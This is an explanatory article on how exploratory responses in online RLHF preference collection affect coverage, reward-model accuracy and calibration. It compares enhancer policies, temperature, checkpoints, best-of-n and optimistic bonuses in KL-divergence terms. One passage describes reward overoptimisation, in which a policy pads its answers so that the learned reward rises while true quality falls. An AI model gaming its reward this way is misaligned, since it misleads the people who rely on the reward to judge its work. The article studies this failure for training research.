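# How Exploratory Responses Change Preference Data and Reward-Model Accuracy

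## Background: how comparisons are collected and used in online preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its responses. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of marks out of ten, which is that people struggle to rate a single answer accurately but find it easier to choose between two.

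Researchers call the language model a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a *reference policy*, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. The *current policy* is the model at the present stage of training, and the *deployed policy* is the one developers use after they stop collecting data. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons exist before training begins, while in online RLHF the current policy keeps producing new responses for labelling, so each version of the model affects the data used to train the next.

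### One round of online training

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe essentially the same loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Produce two responses to each prompt. The standard procedure samples both from the current policy.
3. Ask a labeller which response is better, and add the answer to the comparisons from earlier rounds.
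4. Fit the reward model to the whole collection.
5. Update the policy so that its responses score higher under the new reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Then start again with the updated policy.

In industrial practice, a round can last a week. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Claude and LLaMA 2 sent new models to crowdworkers about once a week, and that the LLaMA 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout. New pairs of any kind are added to a large stock of old ones, so they change the mixture only gradually.

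The labeller is often a model rather than a person. Open-source projects usually can't afford human labels, so Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on public preference data and used it to label the new pairs. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, also score both responses with a given reward function and always mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. The "true reward" in such experiments is another model's output, and the labels can lack the noise of human labels.

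### From labels to rewards

To turn picks into scores, most of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards, the *reward gap*, enters the formula. A gap of 0 makes the label a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model $r$ means choosing its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the average of

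$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model that scores GPT-4's answer two points higher than the other has a loss of 0.13 on this comparison. If the model instead scores it two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the model's parameters much more.

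The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. If only that last layer is trained, the score is a weighted sum of internal features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and training becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Most of the theory about exploration uses this linear case, although it is a crude approximation of a large network.

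Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Suppose the fitted scores for the two South African answers are 1 and 3. Scores of 101 and 103 would fit the label equally well, because the added constant drops out of the difference. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so the labels can't be used to compare scores across prompts. For the same reason, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single score has no meaning as a probability. The labels can, however, constrain the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores widens the gap from 2 to 4 and raises the predicted probability from 88% to 98%, which the data can contradict.

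### From rewards to a policy

The policy update in step 5 trades reward against distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and the penalty coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the price of moving away. The best policy has a closed form:

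$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, take the reference policy and reweight each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

The best policy depends heavily on the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with reference probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the rare one is better by one point of reward. The best policy gives the rare response a probability of 2.7% when $\beta=1$ and 99.6% when $\beta=0.1$. With a weak penalty, the best policy can therefore be very different from the one that training started from, and policies do move far from the reference in real training runs. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from the Claude project, in which the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averaged more than $e^{25}$, or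 about 70 billion.

Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so this solution does not change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. However, this ambiguity causes problems for methods that use an *optimistic bonus*, a term in the reward fit that favours reward models under which some policy would score very well. The fit could increase this term without limit by raising every reward by the same amount, which would not affect how well it matches the comparisons. Chen and colleagues prevent this by measuring rewards relative to the average reward of an *anchor policy*, so that any constant cancels.

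Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, solves the closed form for the reward. A response's reward is then $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the labels, so the policy also serves as the reward model and steps 4 and 5 become one.

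### Exploratory pairs and how to judge what they do

Exploration enters at step 2. An *on-policy pair* is a comparison in which both responses come from the unaltered current policy, for example two samples from the same model at the same settings. The South African pair is not on-policy, since two different models wrote the answers. Methods that explore deliberately often draw the two responses from different policies. The *exploiting response* comes from the best current guess at a good policy, and the *exploring response* comes from a policy altered to reach uncertain or rarely sampled responses. On a geometry problem, the first might be the algebraic solution that the model nearly always writes and the second a short geometric proof that it almost never writes. Xiong and colleagues call the two sources the main agent and the enhancer, and note that the enhancer may be a poor policy because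 it serves only to improve what the main agent learns. Rules for choosing the second policy range from reusing the reference policy to maximising a measure of uncertainty.

The usefulness of the data depends first on *coverage*, which is how well the comparisons determine the reward differences that a given policy depends on. Xiong and colleagues define this exactly for the linear case. If $\Delta_i$ is the feature difference between the two responses in comparison $i$, and $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$ for a small positive $\lambda$, then the uncertainty about a new difference $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$. For example, suppose the two features are length and correctness, $\lambda=1$, and the responses in each of 99 comparisons differ by one unit of length and not at all in correctness. The uncertainty about length falls to 0.1, while the uncertainty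 about correctness stays at 1 and would fall to 0.71 after a single comparison between a right and a wrong answer. Coverage is therefore always relative to a policy, and the 99 comparisons would serve a policy that only had to choose between long and short answers.

Two measures describe the fitted reward model. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher, so a model that ranks 80 pairs out of 100 correctly has an accuracy of 80%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models that report their own uncertainty, calls the same quantity the win rate and counts ties as errors. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. If the reward model predicts 90% on a group of pairs and labellers agree with it on 70% of them, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary,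 the expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins and averages the discrepancy over them:

$$\mathrm{ECE}\approx\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in }B_m-\text{mean prediction in }B_m\,\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. The two measures can come apart. Doubling every score leaves accuracy untouched and makes every prediction more extreme. And where a scoring function supplies the labels and the higher score always wins, the only true frequencies are 0 and 1, so calibration against such labels tells us little about calibration against people.

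Both measures also depend on the set of pairs used to compute them. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can predict well on the distribution that supplied its training pairs and still predict poorly on the responses that an optimised policy produces. This failure can appear as *overoptimisation*, the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that more detailed answers tend to win. Under heavy optimisation, the policy then starts to pad its answers, and the score rises as the answers get worse. Liu and colleagues list repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the symptoms.

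### Why sample unlikely responses at all

An identity from Xiong and colleagues locates the errors that matter. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy that is optimal for it, and $\pi^*$ the policy that is optimal for the true reward $r^*$. Measured by the true reward, and averaged over prompts, the shortfall of the learned policy is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r^*\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

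The second term on the right is large when the reward model overrates the learned policy's responses. On-policy pairs target this error directly because labellers judge those very responses. The first term is large when the reward model underrates the responses that the best policy would give, and on-policy pairs help with this only if the current policy already produces such responses sometimes.

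On-policy sampling may never produce the best response to a prompt. If that response has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 on-policy pairs (20,000 samples) have only a 2% chance of containing it. A response that never appears never gets a label, so its score remains an extrapolation from other responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for online DPO with on-policy pairs, in a case with only two possible responses and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ below about 0.087. For a badly chosen reference policy, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of $J$. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. This happens because the reference policy almost always gives the worse response, so almost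 every pair consists of that response twice and its label carries no information.

Li and colleagues produce the same failure in a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, the best of which starts with very low probability. Over 5,000 iterations of 64 samples each, DPO never samples the best action and settles on an inferior one, while three versions of their exploration bonus all find it. Both demonstrations show that ordinary sampling can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. In both, the responses have nothing in common, so a label on one gives the learner no information about another. A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on comparisons between mediocre answers may raise the probability of a good one that nobody has yet seen. Researchers disagree about how much deliberate exploration adds in that setting.

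Strictly, a response is "never sampled", or outside a policy's support, if its probability is exactly zero. Language models have no such responses unless the sampling procedure cuts off the tail, for instance by keeping only the $k$ most probable tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the softmax function at the end of the computation gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, and that raising or lowering the sampling temperature does not change this. In the closed form above, a response with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero under any reward.

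For data collection, the relevant sense of support is looser and depends on the sampling budget. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "empirical support" for the correct solutions that appear within a stated number of samples. It counts solutions rather than exact wordings, which is sensible because the exact wording of any long text is improbable. For example, 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about $10^{-23}$. From here on, an *off-support response* is one that the current policy gives so rarely, in any equivalent wording, that ordinary sampling would in practice not produce it. An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand is off-support for a run that samples twice per prompt, but not for one that samples a hundred thousand times.

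## How the exploring response is chosen and how far it lies from the policy

If $d(x)$ is the distribution of prompts and the two responses are independent, the pairs that reach the labeller follow

$$P(x,y_1,y_2)=d(x)\,\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_2(y_2\mid x).$$

In on-policy pairs, both responses come from the current policy $\pi$, so $\pi_1=\pi_2=\pi$. Deliberate exploration usually keeps $\pi_1=\pi$ and draws the second response from a different policy $\pi_2$. Offline datasets also pair responses from two policies, which Dong and colleagues note are often the reference policy or models from other developers.

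A new second policy doesn't change how the labeller judges. Two given responses have the same chance of winning wherever they came from, and only the frequency of each pair changes. Suppose the current policy answers a geometry problem with a geometric proof once in a thousand attempts, and the second policy does so 20% of the time. The share of pairs that contain such a proof rises from 0.2% to 20.1%. The first response still comes from the current policy, so the distribution of pairs moves exactly as far as the second policy does:

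$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\times\pi_2\,\|\,\pi\times\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi).$$

All distances below are KL divergences from the exploring policy to the current one, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

The second policy also affects which feature differences the reward model can learn from. For a given prompt, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average features of the two policies' responses, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the covariance matrices of those features. The difference $\Delta$ between the two responses' features then satisfies

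$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]=C_1+C_2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top.$$

With on-policy pairs, the last term vanishes and $2C_1$ remains, so the labels are informative only about features that vary among the model's own samples. If nearly all its answers are algebraic, the labels give almost no information about how geometric proofs compare with algebraic ones. Pairing its answers with those of a second policy that often writes geometric proofs provides that information.

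### The enhancer: maximum uncertainty within a limit

Xiong and colleagues choose the second policy by its uncertainty, using the matrix $\Sigma$ of past feature differences and the norm $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$ from the background section. To see why this norm measures uncertainty, take two linear reward models whose weights differ by a vector $v$. On comparison $i$ they disagree about the reward gap by $v^\top\Delta_i$. Their total disagreement on the old data is

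$$\|v\|_{\Sigma}^2=v^\top\Sigma v=\lambda\|v\|^2+\sum_i(v^\top\Delta_i)^2,$$

where the first term is a small penalty on large weights. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits their disagreement on a new pair:

$$|v^\top\Delta|\le\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|v\|_{\Sigma}.$$

The uncertainty norm is the largest possible ratio of two reward models' disagreement on the new pair to their disagreement on the pairs already labeled. It is large when two models could fit the collected labels almost equally well and still score the new pair very differently.

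A lemma that Xiong and colleagues use limits how many times a new difference of length at most 1 can have an uncertainty above a threshold $c$. With 4,096 features, $\lambda=1$ and $c=0.5$, the limit is about 94,000. It grows with the number of features but does not depend on how long or varied the responses are.

The main agent $\pi_1$ is the optimal policy for the fitted reward model, and the enhancer maximises its uncertainty relative to the main agent. With $\bar\phi(x,\pi)$ for the average features of a policy's responses to $x$, and $b$ for a constant that turns the norm into units of reward, the rule for a batch of $m$ prompts is

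$$\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \Gamma(\pi'),\qquad \Gamma(\pi')=\frac{b}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big\|\bar\phi(x_i,\pi')-\bar\phi(x_i,\pi_1)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_1)\le\Gamma(\pi').$$

Here $\Sigma$ averages over the prompts within each earlier batch instead of summing over them. The constraint limits the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent to $\Gamma/\beta$, so the enhancer may move further when its responses would provide more information. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, an enhancer with $\Gamma=0.2$ may lie up to 2 nats from the main agent. Once further labels have cut the available uncertainty to 0.02, the limit is 0.2 nats. The enhancer therefore moves back towards the main agent as the data accumulate. It can always move some distance while uncertainty remains, because for small shifts the KL divergence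 grows with the square of the shift, while $\Gamma$ grows only in proportion to it.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy that is optimal for the true reward satisfies the constraint in every round. The enhancer has the largest uncertainty of all the policies that satisfy the constraint, so the optimal policy's uncertainty can't be larger. Labelling the enhancer's responses until their uncertainty is small therefore also leaves little uncertainty about the rewards that the optimal policy depends on, even though nobody knows which policy that is.

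$\Gamma$ does not depend on the sign of the shift. In the earlier example, 99 comparisons had cut the uncertainty about length to 0.1 and left the uncertainty about correctness at 1. An enhancer that is right 30 percentage points more often than the main agent therefore scores 0.3 before scaling, and so does one that is wrong 30 points more often. An enhancer that only makes every answer one unit longer scores 0.1. $\Gamma$ also compares only average features, so a second policy with the same averages as the main agent scores zero even if its responses vary much more. That extra variation would still add to $C_2$, and so to how much can be learned from the labels.

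Under the linear model, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. This result doesn't require an earlier dataset. For 4,096 features, $d^2$ alone is about 17 million, roughly twelve times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The result shows how the number of comparisons scales, but it isn't a guide for setting a labelling budget.

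Xiong and colleagues also offer a simpler option for developers whose old data already cover the contrast between the best policy and the reference policy. These developers can draw the second response from the reference policy. Unlike the enhancer, the reference policy gets farther from the current policy as training proceeds. In the earlier two-response example at $\beta=0.1$, training raises the rare response from 1% to 99.6%. The reference policy is then 5.3 nats away, and almost every pair compares the new favourite with the old one.

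Nobody can compute the enhancer exactly for a full neural network, because the uncertainty has no closed form. Some researchers estimate the uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models, and others keep the sampling rule unchanged and add an optimistic bonus to training. Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues keep only the general idea of making the second policy differ from the first while holding the KL divergence moderate. They drop the matrix $\Sigma$, which records what can already be learned from the existing labels, so a response can be unlike anything the current policy writes and still resemble thousands that have already been compared.

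### Changing the temperature or the checkpoint

The cheapest way to get a different second policy is to change the sampling temperature $T$. At each token the model has a probability $p_i$ for every candidate, and sampling at temperature $T$ replaces it with

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the formula at $T=2$ takes their square roots, 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, and divides each by the sum to give about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The rarest token becomes 7.4 times as likely, but the order of the three stays the same, as it does at any temperature.

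The distance for this token is 0.18 nats, and distances add up along the text. If every position looked like this one, a response of 100 tokens would lie about 18 nats from the current policy and one of 500 tokens about 88. At $T=1.25$ the distance is 0.017 nats per token, or 1.7 over 100 tokens. Real text has many positions where one token is nearly certain and others where several are plausible, so the same temperature can give different distances for different prompts.

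Temperature is also a poor way to reach a particular unusual answer, because it changes the probabilities at every token position. In the 100-token example, the expected number of tokens other than the most probable one rises from 10 to 30. A response might use the rarest token once, say to open a geometric proof, and the most probable token at the other 99 positions. At $T=2$ this exact wording becomes about five billion times less likely, because the drop in probability at 99 positions outweighs the increase at one. Other wordings of the same proof may become more likely, but much of the added variety consists of small departures scattered through the text.

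In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team had annotators compare responses from two model variants at varying temperatures, with the stated aim of diversity. The team also sampled from both the previous and the new version in the next round of annotation, which let it compare the versions without extra annotation. In a separate experiment, it drew up to 100 samples per prompt and scored them with a reward model. For the model after RLHF, the temperature that produced the highest maximum score was 1.2 to 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples. The best temperature changed during training, so the team concluded that developers must keep readjusting it. However, a temperature that is good for finding one high-scoring response among many isn't necessarily good for generating the responses that people label.

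Other measurements suggest that temperature is a poor predictor of how different the responses will be. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied temperature and the top-p cutoff, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to $p$. The cutoff had no discernible effect on the diversity of the stories, and temperature had a notable effect on only one model, a version of OLMo fine-tuned on demonstrations. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found a temperature threshold for each model, below which repeated samples are largely identical and can't form preference pairs.

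In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's team relied on different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The two responses a crowdworker saw could come from the same model or from two different ones. Late in the project, the team often deployed several checkpoints at once, from different stages of reinforcement learning and different weekly rounds. They did this partly to track progress and partly because RLHF tends to reduce the policy's entropy, so a single late model would supply increasingly uniform responses. The team wrote that the mixture would "(perhaps)" improve diversity.

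The distance between two checkpoints depends on how much the policy changed in the training between them. No formula limits this distance, and neither company's team reported it for its pairs. An earlier checkpoint mainly brings back responses that training has since made rare. This helps if training suppressed good answers, but an earlier checkpoint is unlikely to produce an answer that no version of the model has given before.

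Developers still build datasets this way. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) collects five candidates for each prompt from four models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.0. The smallest model is included to supply a naturally weaker answer. When another model is trained on pairs from such a pool, neither response in a pair was sampled from that model's own policy.

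### Taking the best or the worst of several samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The exploiting response can be an ordinary sample, and the exploring response can be the best of $n$ others. Anthropic used best-of-$n$ sampling to collect 52,000 of its helpfulness comparisons, usually with $n=16$.

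Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Suppose no two responses have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that an ordinary sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all score lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$, so

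$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

The difference $F(y)-F^-(y)$ is just $\pi(y\mid x)$. Since $a^n-b^n\le n(a-b)$ for any $0\le b\le a\le 1$, it follows that

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)\le n\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

Best-of-$n$ only reweights the responses that the policy already gives, making each at most $n$ times as likely. With $n=16$, a response with a probability of one in a million is chosen at most 16 times in a million. Getting it into a tenth of the pairs would take about 105,000 samples per prompt, even if the reward model always ranked it first.

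The distance has a limit too:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi)\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for $n=4$ and 1.84 for $n=16$, regardless of response length. Many earlier papers treated it as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues disproved this using a model with two equally likely outputs. For that model, the true distance never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the $n$ samples almost never repeat, as is usual for long free-form text. Its value is far too high for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the samples mostly agree.

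The effect of the reweighting depends on the reward model. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores the rarest highest and the most common lowest. Best-of-16 gives them probabilities of about 0.19, 0.67 and 0.15. If the reward model wrongly scores the rarest response lowest instead, that response is chosen only when all 16 samples are copies of it, which has a probability of $10^{-32}$. Best-of-$n$ therefore tends to leave out responses that the reward model underrates, and on-policy pairs already tend to miss those errors. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ beats an ordinary sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time by the reward model's scores, or 94% for $n=16$. If the labeller agrees with the reward model, most labels are therefore predictable.

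Dong and colleagues pair the best response with the worst. They draw half of the samples at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, rank them with the reward model, and drop the pair if the two chosen responses are the same. Their paper gives the number of samples as 8 in one place and as 16 per prompt in another.

The product formula doesn't apply to best-versus-worst pairs, because both responses come from the same set of samples. If all $n$ samples come from one policy, the set contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each distributed like an on-policy pair, so choosing one of them can make any given pair at most $n(n-1)/2$ times likelier. That limit is 28 times for $n=8$ and 120 times for $n=16$. The worst-of-$n$ policy has the same KL limit as the best-of-$n$ policy, since it is the best of $n$ under the negated score, but the two can be far from each other. For long responses that almost never repeat, the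 divergence from the best-of-$n$ to the worst-of-$n$ policy is $(n-1)\big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\big)$. For $n=4$ this is 5.5 nats, while each is only 0.64 nats from the policy that produced the samples.

Dong and colleagues say that this choice is a way to maximise the difference between the two policies, measured by uncertainty, and that it keeps the enhancer's theoretical guarantee. However, the ranking uses predicted reward, and a large predicted gap means that the reward model gives one response a high probability of being preferred. Uncertainty is high when $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is large, which means that the data give little information about the gap. A pair can have both a large predicted gap and high uncertainty, but the procedure does not ensure this.

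### A separately trained exploring policy

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, returns to an explicit measure of uncertainty. The method, PbPO, trains an exploring policy in every round and pairs its responses with those of a "reference policy". This is not the fixed starting model. Jia resets it each round to the policy that the previous round produced, so it corresponds to the current policy here. Writing it as $\pi$, the exploring policy is

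$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi',\;y'\sim\pi}\big[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big]\Big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The formula differs from the enhancer's in two ways. It averages over prompts before taking the norm, so a shift towards longer answers on one prompt can cancel a shift towards shorter answers on another. More importantly, it has no KL limit. If $\pi'$ could be any policy, the maximum would be reached by one that always gives the same response to a given prompt. Its distance from the current policy would be $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, averaged over prompts. For a response of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.01, this is 460 nats.

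The theory doesn't require a limit on how far the exploring response lies from the policy. The proof in the extended version of *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses only the fact that the exploring policy has the highest uncertainty of all the policies considered, including the best one. Controlling its uncertainty therefore controls the best policy's uncertainty too, as in the argument for the enhancer. The proof tracks the number of comparisons and includes no penalty for showing labellers strange text.

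In the experiments, the exploring policy starts as a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B or Qwen2-7B model. The reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the same network. This keeps the features fixed, so $\Sigma$ is easy to compute, but the reward model can't learn new features. A run has 300 rounds of 32 pairs, or 9,600 comparisons, with labels from GPT-4. Jia states the maximisation as one line of the algorithm and doesn't explain how to train a language model to do it. The paper also doesn't report the distance between the exploring policy and the current one. The starting point and the amount of training presumably kept the two policies much closer than the formula requires.

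Jia tested removing the exploring policy and drawing both responses from the previous round's policy. Final accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks shown, which suggests that the exploring policy helped. But without a measured distance, we cannot tell how unusual the helpful responses were.

### Distance and reach

A larger KL divergence doesn't always mean access to rarer responses. Suppose an exploring policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 10% and scales all the others down evenly. The KL divergence of this policy from the current one is only 1.06 nats. Best-of-16 can have a divergence of 1.84 nats and still leave that response at no more than 16 in a million, because it spreads its changes over all the responses that the reward model scores highly. The enhancer's limit would permit the more targeted shift whenever the uncertainty gained is at least $1.06\,\beta$,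 but such a policy is hard to find when nobody has yet seen the response.

The table runs roughly from the rules with a firm limit on distance to the rule with none.

| Source of the exploring response | Distance from the current policy | Extra cost | Uncertainty estimate needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of $n$ samples | At most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats: 0.64 for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ | $n$ samples and scores for each exploring response | No, but needs a reward model for ranking |
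| Best against worst of $n$ | Same limit for each response; no pair more than $n(n-1)/2$ times likelier | $n$ samples and scores for each pair | No, but needs a reward model for ranking |
| Enhancer of Xiong and colleagues | At most $\Gamma/\beta$ nats; shrinks as labels accumulate | Optimising a second policy each round | Yes |
| Higher temperature | Grows with length: 0.017 nats per token at $T=1.25$ and 0.18 at $T=2$ in the example | Almost none | No |
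| Another checkpoint | No general limit; depends on the training in between | Storing and running a second model | No |
| Reference policy | Grows as training moves the current policy away | Running a second model | No, but needs old data with good coverage |
| Exploring policy of Jia | No limit in the formula, and none measured | Optimising a second policy each round | Yes |

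## Whether optimistic bonuses move the data at all

The methods described so far change the pairs directly by choosing where the second response comes from. Optimistic methods instead change the training objective and then usually sample from the resulting policy, so any effect on the data comes one round later.

Three groups published nearly the same bonus in May 2024. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, called their method VPO. Xie and colleagues called theirs XPO, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, chose the name SELM. All three build on the same idea for fitting the reward:

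$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{\mathcal L(r)-\kappa\,V(r)\big\},\qquad V(r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the collected comparisons, $J(\pi;r)$ is the reward-minus-penalty objective from the background section, and $\kappa\ge 0$ is the weight of the bonus. $V(r)$ is the best value any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward.

Suppose two reward models explain the labels equally well, but one also gives a very high score to a geometric proof that nobody has labelled. The bonus favours that model, and a policy trained with that model writes the proof more often. If the proof is good, the developers have found a better response; otherwise, the next labels lower its score.

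### Why the bonus needs an anchor

The closed form for the best policy, $\pi_r$, gives $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response. Averaging over the policy's own responses turns the left side into $V(r)$, so

$$V(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z(x)\big],\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward raises this bonus without changing the fit or the best policy, so the bonus doesn't help choose between policies. Li and colleagues prove that fitting the reward with or without this bare bonus leads to the same set of policies. In the DPO form, the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so $Z(x)$ is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, and the bonus is $\beta\log 1=0$.

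Subtracting the average reward under an anchor policy $\pi_a$ removes the constant. What remains is

$$V(r)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_a\,\|\,\pi_r)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_a\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term does not depend on $r$. Maximising the anchored bonus therefore means increasing the KL divergence from the anchor to the new policy, which training does by lowering the probability of the anchor's responses. Up to the scaling of $\kappa$, all three methods minimise

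$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\kappa\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_a}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Both the effect of the bonus and the theory therefore depend on which anchor is chosen. Mei and colleagues, for example, assume that the anchor is fixed in advance and independent of the algorithm.

### Where the responses come from

VPO's stated algorithm samples both responses from the current policy. Mei and colleagues did this in their summarisation runs. In their benchmark runs, the policy generated one new answer to each prompt, and PairRM, a small ranking model, compared it with the chosen and rejected answers already in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also tried ranking two of the policy's own answers, and reported the best checkpoint from the two procedures. For the language-model experiments, they used the rejected responses as the anchor, so the bonus further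 lowered the probability of responses that had just lost a comparison.

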